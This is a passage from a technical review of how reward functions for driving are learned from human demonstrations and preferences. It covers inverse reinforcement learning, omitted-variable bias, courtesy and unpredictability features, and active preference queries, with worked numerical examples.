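Sheng and colleagues then grouped the drivers by their weights, whereas Sun and colleagues had grouped trajectories by their features. Sheng's team found four styles: fast with a short gap, medium speed with a long gap, medium speed with a shorter gap, and slow with a short gap. They described the last as the usual strategy in heavy traffic. A rush-hour commuter could end up in this group without preferring low speeds or short gaps, because a following driver can't go faster than the car ahead for long.

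For a driver with little data, the method compares a few episodes with each group and assigns the average reward of the closest one. Sheng and colleagues tested this on seven other drivers with more than 60 episodes each, which left enough data to fit a reward for each driver and check the assignment against it. The method assigned at most four of the seven drivers correctly (below 60%) with fewer than six episodes, and six correctly (85.7%) with six, eight or nine. This is promising for a car that has to adapt quickly to a new owner, but the test was small. Sheng and colleagues also didn't separate the drivers' preferences from their usual traffic, so correct assignments may partly reflect people driving on the same roads at the same times.

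### Recordings that show each driver once

Most traffic recordings usually follow a vehicle for about a minute or less, and researchers cannot tell from them whether the same driver returns the next day. The weights fitted to such a track therefore reflect the traffic, the lane and the purpose of the trip as well as the driver's habits. A driver who accelerates hard and cuts across two lanes may be aggressive, or may be a calm person about to miss an exit. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work by Naumann and others in which the learned weights varied considerably with the driving scenario. Differences between tracks are therefore likely to overstate the differences between people.

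*Driving Like Yourself* (2026), a benchmark for personalised driving, compares people under matching conditions. Its reward model turns trajectories into descriptions of style. On one dataset, trajectories of the same style differed less from each other than trajectories of different styles in the same scenario. On a second dataset, organised by person, the model's descriptions closely matched the recorded differences within one person's driving and between people. Holding the scenario constant removes much of the ambiguity in the motorway and roundabout studies.

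*Drive My Way* (2026) separates a person's long-term preference from preferences that change with the situation. Its reward is again a weighted combination of safety, efficiency and comfort, but the settings depend on the driver's current instruction and the scene. Experts review these settings before use. The same person can therefore have one reward when in a hurry and another on a relaxed drive.

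## Adding a missing feature: courtesy and unpredictability

Each driver's weights can describe only the preferences that the feature list covers. When drivers respond to something outside the list, its influence distorts the weights fitted to the listed features. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias.

### A missing cyclist and the lane-centring weight

Suppose a driver prefers the lane centre but moves left to give cyclists room. Let $y$ be the car's distance to the left of the lane centre, in metres. On an empty road the driver's cost is $8y^2$, which is lowest at the centre. Beside a cyclist it is $8y^2 + 8(1-y)^2$, which is lowest half a metre left of centre. Under the maximum-entropy model, the car's position follows a bell curve around the lowest-cost position, with a variance of 1/16 on the empty road and 1/32 beside a cyclist.

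A researcher whose data don't record cyclists fits the cost $wy^2$ to all of this driving, half of which took place beside a cyclist. Fitting sets $w$ so that the expected value of $y^2$, which is $1/(2w)$, equals the observed average.

| Scene | Observed average of $y^2$ | Average of $y^2$ in the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| Beside a cyclist | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| All driving | 0.17 | 0.17 |

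The fitted weight is 2.9 instead of 8, so the driver appears to care about lane position roughly a third as much as they really do. The overall averages in the bottom row match exactly because the best fit requires it, so the error shows up only when the researcher splits the driving by scene.

The fitted weight also depends on the route. It would be 8 on a street with no cyclists and 1.8 on a street with a cyclist always alongside, so two people with identical preferences could get very different weights. A planner using the fitted cost would still steer towards the lane centre beside a cyclist, because that is where $wy^2$ is lowest. On an empty road it would stray too far from the centre for the sake of a smoother ride.

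If the researcher adds the cyclist term and has enough data, the fit recovers both weights of 8. A typical recorded position also becomes about twice as probable.

### Fitting with and without the feature

To test whether a feature belongs in the reward, researchers fit the model to the same demonstrations with and without the feature, then compare the two versions on driving that neither fit used. The comparison needs new driving because an extra feature can't make the best fit to the training data worse, since a weight of zero gives back the old model. Even a column of random numbers would usually improve that fit a little, but the weight it got by chance would usually make predictions on new driving worse.

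### Courtesy as a cost to someone else

Planners that predict how people will react can exploit those reactions, as the car of Sadigh and colleagues did when it merged in front of people to make them slow down. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, argued that such a car is selfish because its cost function covers only its own safety and driving quality. They added a feature for the inconvenience it causes another driver:

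$$f_{\text{courtesy}} = \max\{0,\; C_H - C_H^{\text{alt}}\}$$

Here $C_H$ is the other driver's cost given what the car does, and $C_H^{\text{alt}}$ is the lowest cost that driver could have had in an alternative situation. Suppose the other driver's cost is the squared shortfall from 30 metres per second. If the car merges closely and the driver slows to 26, the cost is 16. If the driver could otherwise have kept to 30, the courtesy feature is 16. If slow traffic would have held the driver to 27, the alternative cost is 9 and the feature is 7. If the car makes room in that same traffic and the driver reaches 28, the feature is zero, and the car gets no bonus for helping. Sun and colleagues justified omitting a bonus by citing the psychological finding that people weigh losses more heavily than gains.

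They considered three alternatives: the car is not there, the car does everything it can to help, or the car carries on as before. The choice can change who goes first. In one simulation, a person wants to turn right while the automated car approaches from the left. Under the first two alternatives, the person could have turned at once, so the courteous car slows down to let them turn. Under the third, the person would have had to wait anyway, so the car causes no extra inconvenience by going first.

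A large courtesy weight can also produce strange driving. In another simulation, the car had to use the oncoming lane to get around an obstacle. It first reversed to block a third car until the oncoming driver had passed. Sun and colleagues noted that this may not be practical on a real road.

### Courtesy in 153 lane changes

Sun and colleagues tested whether people are courteous using 153 lane changes to the left from recordings of Interstate 80 in California. They fitted a cost function to 100 of them, with and without the courtesy feature, using Levine and Koltun's local approximation, and tested both versions on the other 53.

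| Feature | Weight without courtesy | Weight with courtesy |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the target lane | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Difference from the speed limit | 20,800 | 196 |
| Jerk | 580 | 67,000 |
| Steering rate | 391 | 236 |
| Closeness to other cars | 4.37 | 6.53 |
| Courtesy | none | 98,900 |

The features have different units, so comparing weights within a column tells us little, but the changes along a row are informative. When courtesy was added, the speed weight fell by a factor of about 100 and the jerk weight rose by a factor of about 115, so the model's trade-off between speed and jerk changed about 12,000-fold. The old speed weight may have partly reflected courtesy, since a driver who speeds up before merging spares the driver behind from braking. Changes this large also suggest that 100 lane changes are too few to estimate the individual weights well, and Sun and colleagues gave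 no margins of error.

On the 53 unseen lane changes, the courteous model's trajectories were closer to the human ones and left more room for the driver behind. Sun and colleagues called the improvement in fit significant, but they showed its size only in a chart.

Drivers may also leave room because they don't want to be hit from behind, not just out of courtesy. Apart from courtesy, the model's only protection against such a collision is the closeness feature, which adds up $e^{-d}$ over the surrounding cars. If $d$ is in metres, each car's term falls to 0.007 at a distance of five metres, so without courtesy almost nothing in the model favours keeping a normal gap.

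The US 101 study by Huang, Wu and Lv gives better evidence on this point, because its reward has separate features for the risk from behind and for the braking a manoeuvre causes among other cars. Removing the braking feature made the general model clearly less accurate, even with the risk feature kept. That supports something like courtesy, though the models fitted to individual drivers hardly got worse without the braking feature.

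Even if people are courteous, their level of courtesy may not suit an automated car. Sun and colleagues suggested that a designer might choose a higher weight on courtesy, particularly for a car without passengers. They also noted that the problem of being courteous to many people at once remains unsolved.

### Keeping away from unpredictable cars

Drivers may also keep away from a car that behaves erratically. Samavi, Shkurti and Schoellig (2023), in *Does Unpredictability Influence Driving Behavior?*, measured such behavior with a neural network that forecasts the movements of motorway traffic. A nearby car's unpredictability, $z$, is the average distance between its actual positions and those the network forecast 0.2 seconds earlier.

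Their baseline reward has five features: distance from the target lane, difference from the average speed of nearby traffic, turning rate, and closeness in time to the cars ahead and to the car behind. They call the last two time to collision, but the formulas divide the gap by the speed of the following car instead of the closing speed, which makes them measures of time headway. For a car straight ahead at distance $d$, with one's own speed $v$, the baseline penalty and the added one are

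$$\exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{t^2 v^2}\right) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \exp\left(-\frac{d^2 - c z^2}{t^2 v^2}\right)$$

where $t$ and $c$ are constants. An unpredictable car therefore counts as if it were closer. At a speed of 20 metres per second, with $t$ equal to one second, a predictable car 20 metres ahead gives a penalty of 0.37. If $cz^2$ is 100, the penalty rises to 0.47, the same as for a predictable car 17.3 metres ahead.

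Samavi and colleagues used lane changes from I-80, US 101 and the German highD recordings. They fitted the models to 917 lane changes and tested them on 163 others. They treated three levels of congestion separately on each American road, but the following table combines them. The error is the average distance between the model's trajectory and the human's.

| Road | Test lane changes | Error without unpredictability | Error with it | Reduction |
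|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-80 | 90 | 3.88 m | 3.80 m | 2% |
| US 101 | 65 | 5.11 m | 4.52 m | 12% |
| German motorways | 8 | 4.39 m | 4.13 m | 6% |

Samavi and colleagues reported an average improvement of 5.86%. The larger model did better on all seven of their separate test sets, which would happen about once in 128 times if each result were a coin toss. The gain is therefore probably real, but it is about 30 centimetres on an error of more than four metres.

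In individual scenes, the larger model, like the human drivers, waited longer before entering a lane when the car ahead was also changing lane, or when a car behind sped up to close the gap. In another scene, the car ahead accelerated away and the human driver moved closer, but the model kept its distance because the sudden acceleration had made the other car unpredictable. The unpredictability formula, like the badly shaped collision feature in the German motorway test, penalises a situation that is becoming safer.

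### Why a better fit can mislead

Samavi and colleagues point out that their larger model has two more weights, so any feature sufficiently unlike the existing ones might have improved the fit. The formula partly addresses this objection. When $z$ is zero, the new features are identical to the old ones, so the extra weights can help only through the forecasting errors. But a forecast can be wrong for reasons other than erratic driving, such as a noisy recording or stop-and-go traffic.

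As a placebo test, the researchers could shuffle the forecasting errors among the cars, refit the model and see how much of the gain remains. They could also analyze erratic drivers separately. Erratic driving was rare in their recordings, so an average over all lane changes could hide a large effect of the feature in those few scenes.

Samavi (2021) called the improvements modest in an earlier thesis version of the work, *Accounting for Unpredictability in Autonomous Driving Behaviour*. One average in the thesis probably overstates the benefit, because it leaves out the runs in which the weight on unpredictability behind the car was practically zero (0.00001 or less).

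Testing on unseen driving doesn't rule out a stand-in feature either. In the cyclist example, suppose most cyclists ride on streets with a painted cycle lane. A feature for cycle lanes would then improve predictions on new recordings from the same city almost as much as a feature for cyclists. But a planner that used the cycle-lane feature would move left beside an empty cycle lane and pass close to a cyclist on a street without one. To expose the stand-in, the test has to include scenes with cyclists but no cycle lane, or with a cycle lane but no cyclists.

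### Scenes that need different terms

The most useful features also depend on the scene. In 2020, Naumann and others reviewed commonly used cost terms and used IRL to study how well they explain human driving. The learned weights varied with the scenario, so one feature list with one set of weights is unlikely to suit a motorway, a roundabout and a city street equally well.

Some of this variation follows from the mathematics. If a motorway recording contains no cyclists, the cyclist feature is zero on every trajectory, and any weight on it fits equally well. If a feature varies only slightly, its weight depends mostly on noise. So a small weight, or no gain from adding a feature, can mean either that drivers didn't care about the feature or that the recording contained too few situations to show whether they did.

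*Probabilistic Prediction of Interactive Driving Behavior via Hierarchical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) deals with part of the problem by splitting driving into discrete decisions and continuous trajectories. Each decision has its own features and weights, because the decision usually determines the driver's goal. This makes the features more relevant but divides the demonstrations among more weights, and a designer still has to list the decisions and the features for each.

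### Is anything missing?

Before looking for a new feature, a researcher can compare the weighted sum with a more flexible model. If a neural network with the same information predicts people much better, the sum is missing something. *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* compares a sum of seven hand-made features with a neural network that scores the planned and predicted trajectories directly. On 2,246 scenes of city driving, the sum ranked the trajectory closest to the human's in its top three 69.9% of the time and the network did so 68.6% of the time, a difference too small to show which predicts better.

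This suggests that the seven features captured most of what either model could learn from about 10,500 training scenes, but it doesn't show that the list was complete. A network may need more data to find a rare effect, and neither model could use information that the recordings left out. The researchers thought that a linear cost can't fully reflect how a driver judges a situation.

### Building features from smaller parts

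Sometimes a missing feature is a combination of features already on the list. Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010), in *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on a simulated highway with two kinds of expert driver. The lawful driver does not go fast in the right lane, while the outlaw goes fast but slows down near police cars.

A weighted sum of separate speed and lane features can't express the lawful driver's rule. Suppose going fast should add 1 to the reward in the left lane and subtract 1 in the right lane. In a weighted sum, going fast changes the reward by the same amount in every lane, so no weights can produce both values. The model needs a feature that is active only when the car is both fast and in the right lane.

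Levine and colleagues wrote an algorithm that starts with a large collection of simple features and joins the relevant ones with "and". They compared it with several rivals on a stretch of highway that was not in the training data:

| Method | Lawful: mispredictions | Lawful: average speed | Outlaw: mispredictions | Outlaw: average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0% | 2.41 | 0% | 2.38 |
| Feature construction | 22.9% | 2.31 | 24.2% | 2.38 |
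| Boosting, given a speed feature first | 24.1% | 2.41 | 24.8% | 2.54 |
| Maximum-margin planning | 27.0% | 1.07 | 27.2% | 1.06 |
| Abbeel and Ng's algorithm | 38.6% | 1.05 | 39.3% | 1.06 |

The last two methods learn a plain weighted sum, and their cars drove near the lowest speed. Levine and colleagues attributed the failure of the maximum-margin method largely to the many irrelevant features in the collection. Adding features in the hope of covering everything can therefore make the result worse.

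The boosting method also builds new features, by training classifiers to tell the expert's path from the current best path. With a helpful first feature, it matched the lawful expert's average speed exactly. But its lawful car still sometimes sped in the right lane, and its outlaw car often sped past police cars. Levine and colleagues explained that boosting looks at only two paths, while their own algorithm considers every state the car could be in.

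A constructed feature such as "fast and in the right lane" is easy to read, and Levine and colleagues could move the learned reward to any new environment that has the component features. Later, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Levine, Popovic and Koltun (2011) replaced the "and" rules with a smooth nonlinear function and learned how relevant each feature was. Both methods still depend on the initial collection of features, so neither could describe the outlaw's rule without a police-car feature.

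### Naming the missing feature in words

A language model can propose a feature that nobody put on the list. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, built such a system, called ALGAE, with Julie Shah at MIT. It repeats four steps:

1. Fit the weights of the current features by maximum-entropy IRL and compute the best trajectory.
2. Give a language model that trajectory, the human's trajectory and a description of the scene, and ask for one feature that explains the difference.
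3. Have the language model write code that computes the feature.
4. Add the feature, refit the weights, and stop if the new best trajectory is close enough to the human's.

The language model suggests which features might matter, and their weights are learned from the demonstrations. Peng and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and tested the system on grid mazes and robots, not on cars. In one task, a robot arm carried a cup of coffee and had to avoid passing over a laptop. They then moved the relevant objects to see whether the learned reward still worked. They scored trajectories from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best possible.

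| Missing feature | ALGAE | Language model sets features and weights | Reward learned from raw positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three maze features | 1.00 each | 0.76 to 0.81 | 0.44 to 0.62 |
| Distance from the laptop | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| Height above the table | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Keeping the cup upright | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Distance from a person | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.44 |

The reward learned from raw positions did little better than choosing trajectories at random, so named features help a lot when demonstrations are few. The language model alone tended to add many irrelevant features. This was a bigger problem on a real four-legged robot in a cluttered room, where the model included the robot's position relative to every object. For distance from a person, the feature most like collision avoidance in driving, ALGAE did no better than the language model alone.

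To decide when to stop, Peng and colleagues compared trajectories using the true features, which they knew because they had designed the tasks. Nobody has such a list for human drivers, so a car maker would have to ask people whether the new trajectory is right or test predictions on unseen driving. A feature that only stands in for the true one can pass the second test. The method also works only when the language model's common-sense assumptions match what the person was doing.

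In the cyclist example, the system would compare a car half a metre left of centre with one in the centre. If the scene description lists the cyclist, a language model could easily name distance to cyclists as the missing feature. If the sensors didn't record the cyclist, the model would have to explain the shift with something else in the data, such as the parked cars or the lane markings.

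## Weights learned from people's choices between trajectories

Preference-based learning, a close relative of IRL, infers a reward function from people's choices between trajectories. The reward function is usually the same weighted sum of features as in IRL. A researcher shows someone two trajectories and asks which is better. One of them may be terrible, whereas recordings of ordinary traffic contain very few crashes. In the German motorway test, none of the human drivers hit another car, but many of the simulated drivers fitted to them did.

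Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, applied the idea to simulated driving. They argued that people struggle to demonstrate some manoeuvres, such as aggressive ones, and to give a trajectory a numerical score, but can easily say which of two trajectories they prefer. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, added that people's preferences tend to differ from their demonstrations. For instance, someone who wants a car to drive more defensively than they do would never show that preference in their own driving.

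### From a choice to a belief about the weights

The usual model of a choice between trajectories $A$ and $B$ is

$$P(A \mid w) = \frac{e^{w \cdot f(A)}}{e^{w \cdot f(A)} + e^{w \cdot f(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w \cdot (f(A) - f(B))}}$$

This is the maximum-entropy model with only two trajectories to choose from, so the sum that Levine and Koltun had to approximate has two terms. The person chooses $A$ over $B$ 73% of the time if $A$'s reward is one unit higher, and 95% of the time if it is three units higher.

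Most IRL methods in driving return a single set of weights. Bıyık and Sadigh's method instead keeps a probability distribution over all possible weights and updates it after every answer with Bayes' rule:

$$p(w \mid \text{answer}) \propto P(\text{answer} \mid w)\, p(w)$$

Weights that made the person's answer likely gain probability, and the others lose it. The distribution has no simple formula, so the program represents it with 1,000 sampled weight vectors. Their average is the final estimate, and their spread shows how uncertain it is. Bıyık and Sadigh limited the length of the weight vector to 1 because doubling every weight does not change which trajectory a perfectly consistent person prefers.

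A small example has two features, slowness and closeness to another car, and three candidate drivers. In trajectory A, the car keeps its speed but passes close to the other car (slowness 0, closeness 3). In trajectory B, it slows down and stays clear (slowness 2, closeness 1). The person chooses B.

| Candidate | Weight on slowness | Weight on closeness | Chance of choosing A | Belief before | Belief after |
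|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried | −0.9 | −0.3 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Balanced | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Cautious | −0.3 | −0.9 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.51 |

The cautious candidate is now the most probable, but not by much, because a balanced driver would also choose B half the time. If the person chose B in five such questions, its probability would reach 0.89.

### Choosing the next question

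Some questions are a waste of the person's time. If one trajectory is both faster and further from the other car, all three candidates will probably choose it, and the answer reveals nothing about which of them the person resembles. Sadigh and colleagues therefore had the program construct each question from what it had learned so far. Their method looks for the pair of trajectories whose answer will remove the most probability from the distribution over weights, whichever answer the person gives:

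$$\max_{A,\,B} \; \min\{\, E[1 - P(A \mid w)],\; E[1 - P(B \mid w)] \,\}$$

The expectations are averages over the current beliefs about the weights. In driving simulations, this method learned the right reward faster than methods that either did not choose questions actively or did not construct them.

The small example shows a weakness in the criterion. The next table lists scores for three questions before the person has answered any. The last column is the information gain, which is how much we expect an answer to reduce the uncertainty about the weights.

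| Question | Hurried picks first | Balanced picks first | Cautious picks first | Probability removed | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and close, or slow and clear | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.15 bits |
| Fast and clear, or slow and close | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Two identical trajectories | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

Under the exact logistic model, a question about two identical trajectories scores as high as possible on probability removed, even though the person would answer at random. Information gain avoids this by subtracting the part of the uncertainty that comes from the person's inconsistency. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024), a longer version of Bıyık and Sadigh's study, uses information gain to choose questions in its simulations, but uses the older criterion, probability removed, to choose questions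 for real people.

*Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) describes another criterion, maximum regret. The program compares pairs of weight sets that are both still plausible and finds the best trajectory for each set. It selects the pair in which each trajectory would be as bad as possible for someone with the other weights, then asks the person being studied to choose between the two trajectories. Such questions are easy to answer, and the answers rule out the mistakes that would matter most.

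In Bıyık and Sadigh's driving task, the earlier method took 79 seconds to construct each question, so someone answering 150 questions would have waited 3.3 hours. They reduced this to about 5.5 seconds per question, or 14 minutes in total, by preparing ten questions at once. The program starts with 500,000 random pairs of trajectories and keeps the 200 most informative. It then repeatedly finds the two most similar pairs and discards the less informative one, until ten are left.

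The disadvantage is that the tenth question in a batch can't make use of the first nine answers. Bıyık and Sadigh proved only a loose limit on the loss. To guarantee removing 90% as much probability as the best possible strategy, their method might need 23 times as many questions. In practice it needed far fewer.

### Ten people on a simulated road

Bıyık and Sadigh asked ten people 150 questions each about short drives past one other car, shown from above in a simple simulator. The other car always followed the same path. The reward had four features: staying in a lane, speed, heading, and distance from the other car.

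The learned weights were very similar across people. Bıyık and Sadigh thought this was natural because the task mainly models ordinary driving, and they noted that Sadigh and colleagues had found the same in 2017. After about 70 questions, the learned reward already produced safe and sensible driving. However, they fixed the car's speed, so this tested only steering and not how the reward balanced speed against safety.

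Two of the ten people differed from the rest on collision avoidance, and the estimates of their weights were more uncertain. One preferred hitting the other car to leaving the road. The other considered some of the collisions near misses and thought them acceptable to keep up speed. Bıyık and Sadigh suggested that the difference could correspond to a more aggressive driving style.

Neither reason fits that description well. The person who saw near misses may have wanted to avoid collisions as much as anyone but judged the pictures differently. Seen from above, two small rectangles that touch for a moment don't look much like a crash. The model computes closeness from the cars' exact positions, so it can account for such an answer only through a low weight or chance.

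The four features could not directly express the preference of the person who would rather crash than leave the road, because none of them measures distance from the road edge. The lane feature is the nearest substitute, but it treats a car between two lanes much the same as a car drifting onto the verge. The fit could account for this person's answers only by changing the lane and collision weights, and no change would account for all of them. This is the same omitted-variable problem as with the missing cyclist, and it may be why the estimates stayed uncertain.

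The same people also answered 150 questions about a simulated robot that tosses an object towards two baskets. Their weights fell into four groups. Some people preferred the far basket but thought the near one was better than a miss. Three people preferred the near basket. Others preferred a long throw that missed to one that landed in the near basket, because the long throw was at least an attempt at the far one. The last group resembled the first, but its weights were less certain because its members did not know how to judge throws that landed between the baskets.

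The method found differences between people in the tossing task, so it does not always give everyone the same weights. This makes the agreement about driving more interesting. But according to the longer version of the study, the researchers told people to aim for safe and efficient driving but let them choose their own target in the tossing task. The two people who differed on collisions did so despite the driving instruction.

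### A fifth feature learned from each person

In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) tested the driving task on 15 people to see whether using hand-chosen features masked differences between them. They fitted weights to four hand-chosen features, then computed the best trajectory for each person. These trajectories were nearly identical for 14 of the 15 people.

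They then added a feature that was learned rather than designed by hand. For each person, a small neural network converts the car's situation into a number between −1 and 1, and learns from that person's choices which situations should get a high number. The reward is still a weighted sum, but one of its terms can be almost any function of the situation. With the extra feature, the model predicted people's choices 2% to 21% better for all but one person, and the best trajectories differed more between people.

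The example commands in *FeatureLearningPrefs*, the code that accompanies the study, collect 100 answers for training and 75 for testing. With 75 test questions, an improvement of 2% is one or two extra correct answers, which could easily be luck, while 21% is at least a dozen. Improvement in 14 of 15 people is unlikely to be luck, so the four hand-chosen features were evidently missing something that affected people's choices.

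It is less clear whether what the hand-chosen features missed differs from person to person. A network might learn something that everyone cares about, such as how abruptly the car steers, and would then predict everyone's choices better without revealing any difference between them. The greater variety of trajectories doesn't prove that people differ, because networks trained on two samples of the same person's answers would also differ. A researcher could check by using one person's network to predict another person's choices. If it predicted them as well as the second person's own network did, the missing feature would be shared. Asking the same people again a week later would show how much of the variety was noise.

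The printed formula for the lane feature is also probably missing a minus sign. Its value increases as the car moves away from the lane centre, although Katz and colleagues describe higher values as better. If the mistake is only in print, it doesn't affect the results. If the fitting used the same formula, the lane weight could become negative to compensate, but the feature would still have the wrong shape and would change most steeply far from any lane.

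Katz and colleagues had good reason to compare best trajectories. *Active Preference Learning* (2020) recommends judging a learned reward by the behaviour it produces, because users care how the robot moves, not which weights its planner contains. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) apply the same idea to choosing questions in *A Generalized Acquisition Function*. Their method avoids questions that would only distinguish between weights that lead to the same behaviour.

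This standard is lenient for finding differences between people, though. If a scene offers a trajectory that is close to the best on every feature, people with very different weights will share a best trajectory. In the small example, the hurried, balanced and cautious drivers all preferred the trajectory that was both fast and clear.

### Asking for more than a choice

A choice between two trajectories can provide at most one bit of information, and the first question in the example provided only 0.15 bits. Researchers have therefore looked for answers that provide more information but are still easy to give.

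In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) also asked people which feature was most responsible for their choice. Their driving reward had seven features:

- closeness to the lane centre
- closeness to the edge of the road
- alignment with the road
- distance to other cars
- speed
- being in the right lane
- driving in reverse

They assumed that people are more likely to name a feature if it contributes more to the difference in reward. Write $\Delta_k$ for the difference between the two trajectories on feature $k$. The chance of naming that feature is then

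$$P(k \mid w) = \frac{\exp(\beta\,|w_k \Delta_k|)}{\sum_j \exp(\beta\,|w_j \Delta_j|)}$$

where $\beta$ measures how reliably people identify the right feature. People should therefore name a feature that matters a lot to them, unless the two trajectories hardly differ on it.

Suppose the person in the example chose B and gave closeness as the reason. With $\beta = 1$, a cautious driver would name closeness 77% of the time, a balanced one 50% and a hurried one 23%. The belief in the cautious candidate therefore rises from 0.51 to 0.66. The calculation treats the choice and the reason as independent evidence, so someone can choose the wrong trajectory and still name the right feature. But if people who misread a scene give a reason that matches their mistaken choice, the method counts the same mistake twice.

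In a pilot with a few people, Basu, Singhal and Dragan unexpectedly found that participants chose the trajectory with the higher reward more consistently when they also named a feature as the reason for their choice. The estimated consistency parameter was 5.65, up from 1.6 when they only compared trajectories. For two trajectories half a unit of reward apart, this means choosing the better one 94% of the time instead of 69%. The researchers thought the improvement might be because their algorithm chose pairs that differed on only a few features, which are easier to compare, and because people felt that thinking about features helped them.

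In the main study, ten students answered 20 questions of each type. The researchers learned two rewards for each student, one from each type, and showed the resulting trajectories side by side in ten new scenes. The students preferred the trajectory from the reward learned with feature questions 74% of the time. They also rated it higher for safety, efficiency and whether they would like to ride in the car.

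The comparison favors the method that asks for reasons, because its 20 questions require 40 answers. A fairer test would have used the same amount of the student's time for both methods. The participants were also comfortable with features such as alignment with the road, but other car owners might not be. Still, most participants thought the extra question was worth answering.

People sometimes don't know why they prefer a trajectory. In simulations with one set of true weights, letting people skip the feature question when they were unsure improved learning. But when Basu, Singhal and Dragan had the algorithm account for likely skips in choosing its questions, it learned about as poorly as with no feature questions. They suspected that choosing questions by how much probability they would remove worked badly with this more realistic model of the user.

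Wilde and colleagues replaced the choice with a slider, so people could show how strongly they preferred one trajectory. Choosing A over B rules out the weights that favour B. A slider position between the ends also rules out weights that favour A by too much or too little. Wilde and colleagues proved that if people answer without mistakes, a slider's worst-case error is never larger than that of a choice on the same questions.

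Some people push the slider to the end for a slight preference, while others save the end for extreme cases. The method therefore learns how large a difference in reward makes each person push the slider all the way. Otherwise, someone who likes extreme answers could appear to have stronger preferences than they have. The slider helped in driving simulations and in two user studies with a real robot that serves drinks.

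*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) continues the work on reasons by asking people which features of an example they like as well as which example they prefer. It studies preferences in general rather than driving in particular. Such questions could help explain the unusual participants in the driving study. If someone prefers a crash to leaving the road, their reason would immediately reveal the feature missing from the reward, provided they can name one that isn't on the designer's list. Basu, Singhal and Dragan's participants could choose only from the seven features already in the reward.

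### Do people agree, or is the task too simple?

The ten people's weights may be similar because they want similar driving, or because the experiment gave them little opportunity to disagree. One reason to suspect the experiment is that participants were told to be safe and efficient, so someone who enjoys fast driving may well have answered as they thought a sensible driver should.

Another reason is that Bıyık and Sadigh's questions used trajectories generated from random sequences of steering and acceleration, which rarely produce a ride anyone would want. People can still say which of two bad trajectories is worse, so the weights can be learned. But most people agree that a car should not spin across the road or hit another car, and their answers about such errors are little help in finding out whether they prefer a headway of one second or two. Basu, Singhal and Dragan avoided this by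 using only trajectories that were optimal for some plausible reward, after rejecting rewards that encouraged crashes. However, they did not publish each person's weights, so their study can't show whether people disagreed more when both options were reasonable.

The samples are also small. If two people in a sample of ten differ from the rest, the share of such people in the whole population could be between about 3% and 56%. A car maker would design very different products if the share were 3% than if it were 56%.

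Basu, Bıyık and colleagues (2019) later found more variation on some features in *Active Learning of Reward Dynamics from Hierarchical Queries*, which added a fifth feature for closeness to the edge of the road. Their ten participants had similar weights on speed and on distance from other cars, but their weights on lane centring and boundary distance varied widely. The task was again a simulated drive with one other car, so people can weight some features differently even in a simple task.

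This result is hard to interpret for two reasons. First, before testing individuals, the researchers learned a general reward from 50 sets of questions and used it as everyone's starting point. This would have drawn the ten people's estimates towards each other, so the real differences could be larger than the reported ones. Second, the published plot combines all ten people's distributions into one curve per feature, so a wide curve could mean either that people have different weights or that each person's weight is uncertain. The weights for lane centring and boundary distance are the most likely to be uncertain, because the two features change together when a car drifts towards the edge, as the German motorway test showed. Separate curves for each person would distinguish the two explanations.

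Basu, Bıyık and colleagues suspected that one person's preferences change during a drive, for example when another car cuts in, and set out to measure this change. In ordinary comparisons, the resulting inconsistency would count as noise. They therefore began each question with a short clip that set the scene, then asked for two choices in a row, the second continuing from the trajectory the person had just picked. Their model had two sets of weights per person and learned what made the person switch between them.

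The two sets were nearly the same, with average rewards that differed by 6% to 12% depending on the person, and the researchers found no significant evidence that people switched. They suggested that because very few of the possible rewards produce legal driving, most of the questions went to finding those rewards and too few were left to tell them apart. They also suggested that a simulator may be too artificial to make anyone angry or impatient.

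People could nevertheless tell different weights apart. Participants rated trajectories from the learned weights above those from altered copies, in which the researchers had typically changed each weight by about half. They rated trajectories from much more heavily altered weights lowest. Legal driving is a small region, but people notice differences close to it, which suggests that researchers could also find differences between people there by asking better questions.

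Such questions need scenes in which a car can't satisfy every preference. In a narrow street with a parked van and an oncoming cyclist, for example, the car has to give up speed, clearance or its place in the lane. *The Reasonable Crowd* (2021) collected preferences in scenarios selected to expose such trade-offs between driving rules. Its dataset is much larger than those of the earlier studies and covers more realistic and varied traffic. Its questions did not depend on earlier answers. It relied on a crowd's judgement, which is a good way to learn what most people find reasonable, but pooling answers hides individual differences unless researchers also analyse each person's answers separately.

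Recent work has moved further from measuring individuals. *PrefDrive* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2025) used preferences to improve language models that drive. The project page for Tsukada Lab's *Multi-PrefDrive* lists keeping a safe distance and accelerating smoothly among the preferences the models should learn. Nearly everyone shares these preferences, so they are sensible training goals, but they don't show where people differ.

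*CRED* (2026) returns to weighted sums of named features and needs only six questions per task. Its tasks are moving a robot arm over a table and choosing a route across different surfaces. The researchers set the true weights themselves and measured how closely the learned rewards matched them. In the table task, passing over electronics counted 20 times as heavily as passing over fruit. This tests how well a method recovers a known reward, but it cannot measure how much people's preferences vary. Six questions might be few enough to ask every new car owner, if they were about driving scenes where owners disagree.

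## How people drive and how they want to be driven

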